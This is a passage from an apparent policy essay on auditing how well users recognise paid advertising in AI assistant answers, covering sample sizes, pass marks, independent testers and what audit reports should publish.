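The auditor therefore has to run the same assistant many times with and without the commercial instruction, because answers vary. If the recommendation rate is 40% with the instruction and 30% without, 100 runs of each would give the 10-point difference a margin of error of 13 points either way, too wide to establish any effect. With 1,000 runs of each, the margin is about 4 points.

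One of Qiu and Mei's requirements for trustworthy commercial influence is that users, auditors or regulators can determine that it occurred. An audit could meet this requirement even if no user recognized the influence. A log can record how long an "Ad" label was on the screen, but not how the user interpreted it.

### Where to set the pass mark

A fixed pass mark, like those for safety symbols and medicine leaflets, is known in advance and lets people compare companies. But the number is hard to choose, because no experiment on AI answers has shown how much a really good label can achieve in ordinary use. A mark of 85% might be easy to reach for an ad in a box and impossible for one woven into the answer.

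A fixed mark also shouldn't apply to net recognition. If 25% of people call an unpaid card an ad, net recognition can't exceed 75 points even when every user spots every ad. Setting a minimum for recognition and a separate maximum for false alarms makes more sense.

The alternative is to compare a label with the best that users could do. Researchers would add a fourth group and tell its members, just before the pointing question, which card is the ad. Suppose 92% of them tap the right card, and the rest aren't paying attention. The current label then achieves (60 − 25) ÷ (92 − 25), or about 52%, of the possible improvement over the ad-free group. This method avoids blaming the company for participants who tap at random, but it is harder to explain to the public. A company could also improve its score by making the fourth group's message confusing, so the regulator would have to write that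 message.

A reasonable compromise would be to start with the relative measure, collect a year of results and then set fixed pass marks that rise with the possible harm. A limit of 5% could apply from the beginning to the share of users who believe that a paid card is the assistant's own independent choice, because that mistake does the most harm. The 5% figure is a judgment call based on the limit for dangerous misreadings of safety symbols.

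Whatever the pass mark, the result's whole margin of error should fall on the passing side. Otherwise a company could test 20 people, get a lucky result and stop testing.

### Who should run the test

The company that runs the assistant can test users' understanding most cheaply because it controls the interface, holds the payment records and can assign millions of users to different versions. It also has the most to lose from an accurate result. Diamond and colleagues observe that a party in a lawsuit is unlikely to call witnesses whose views conflict with its interests, and a company choosing its own questions and sample is similarly tempted to avoid unfavorable findings.

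Academics and consumer groups have no such conflict, but they have little money and no access to the logs. Phone apps, where much of the use takes place, are also harder for them to alter than web pages in a participant's browser. Cost is a barrier in court as well. Ritti (2025), in *Court upholds ‘Made in USA’ false ad award, injunction, without survey evidence*, calls consumer surveys valuable but potentially cost-prohibitive. That is a reason to make the company pay for the test, and to accept other proof that an ad misled people.

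A regulator could run all the tests itself. This would be the most independent arrangement but probably the slowest, and the regulator would have to keep up with labels that change every few months.

It seems best for the company to pay for the test and display the versions, while an outside tester chosen by the regulator writes the questions, draws the sample and keeps the data. If companies chose the testers, testers that found problems would soon lose business. The main objection is privacy, since the tester would see people's conversations. Participants would have to agree to that, and those who agree may be more trusting than average, which could make recognition look lower than it is.

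### What to publish

A test of whether users understand should report at least as much as a survey presented in an American court. Diamond and colleagues say the party presenting a survey should describe the population, how it drew the sample, the response rate, the evidence that respondents were attentive and honest, and any likely sources of bias. The opposing side can then examine every question.

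For AI ads, the report should also include pictures of each version, the name of the model, the dates, and the number of people in each group who gave each answer. It should list every label the company tested, because if a company tries ten equally good labels and publishes only the best result, chance will make that label look better than it is.

The results for noticing, pointing, understanding and choice should stay separate. A single "transparency score" would let good results on noticing offset bad ones on knowing who paid, though it would be easier to put in a headline. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* similarly uses different scales for the benefit to the shopper, the model's output and the judges' opinions in its simulated shop.

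Companies will object that this exposes their designs to competitors. The objection is weak for labels, which anyone can see by opening the app. It is stronger for unreleased formats, but a delay until launch would address it.

Publishing detectors poses a more serious risk, because an advertiser can use one to choose wording it won't detect, as Kim and colleagues did. Touché keeps its final test examples unpublished, which makes it harder for competitors to tune their software to the answers. Regulators could likewise withhold their enforcement detectors and still publish everything about the tests on people.
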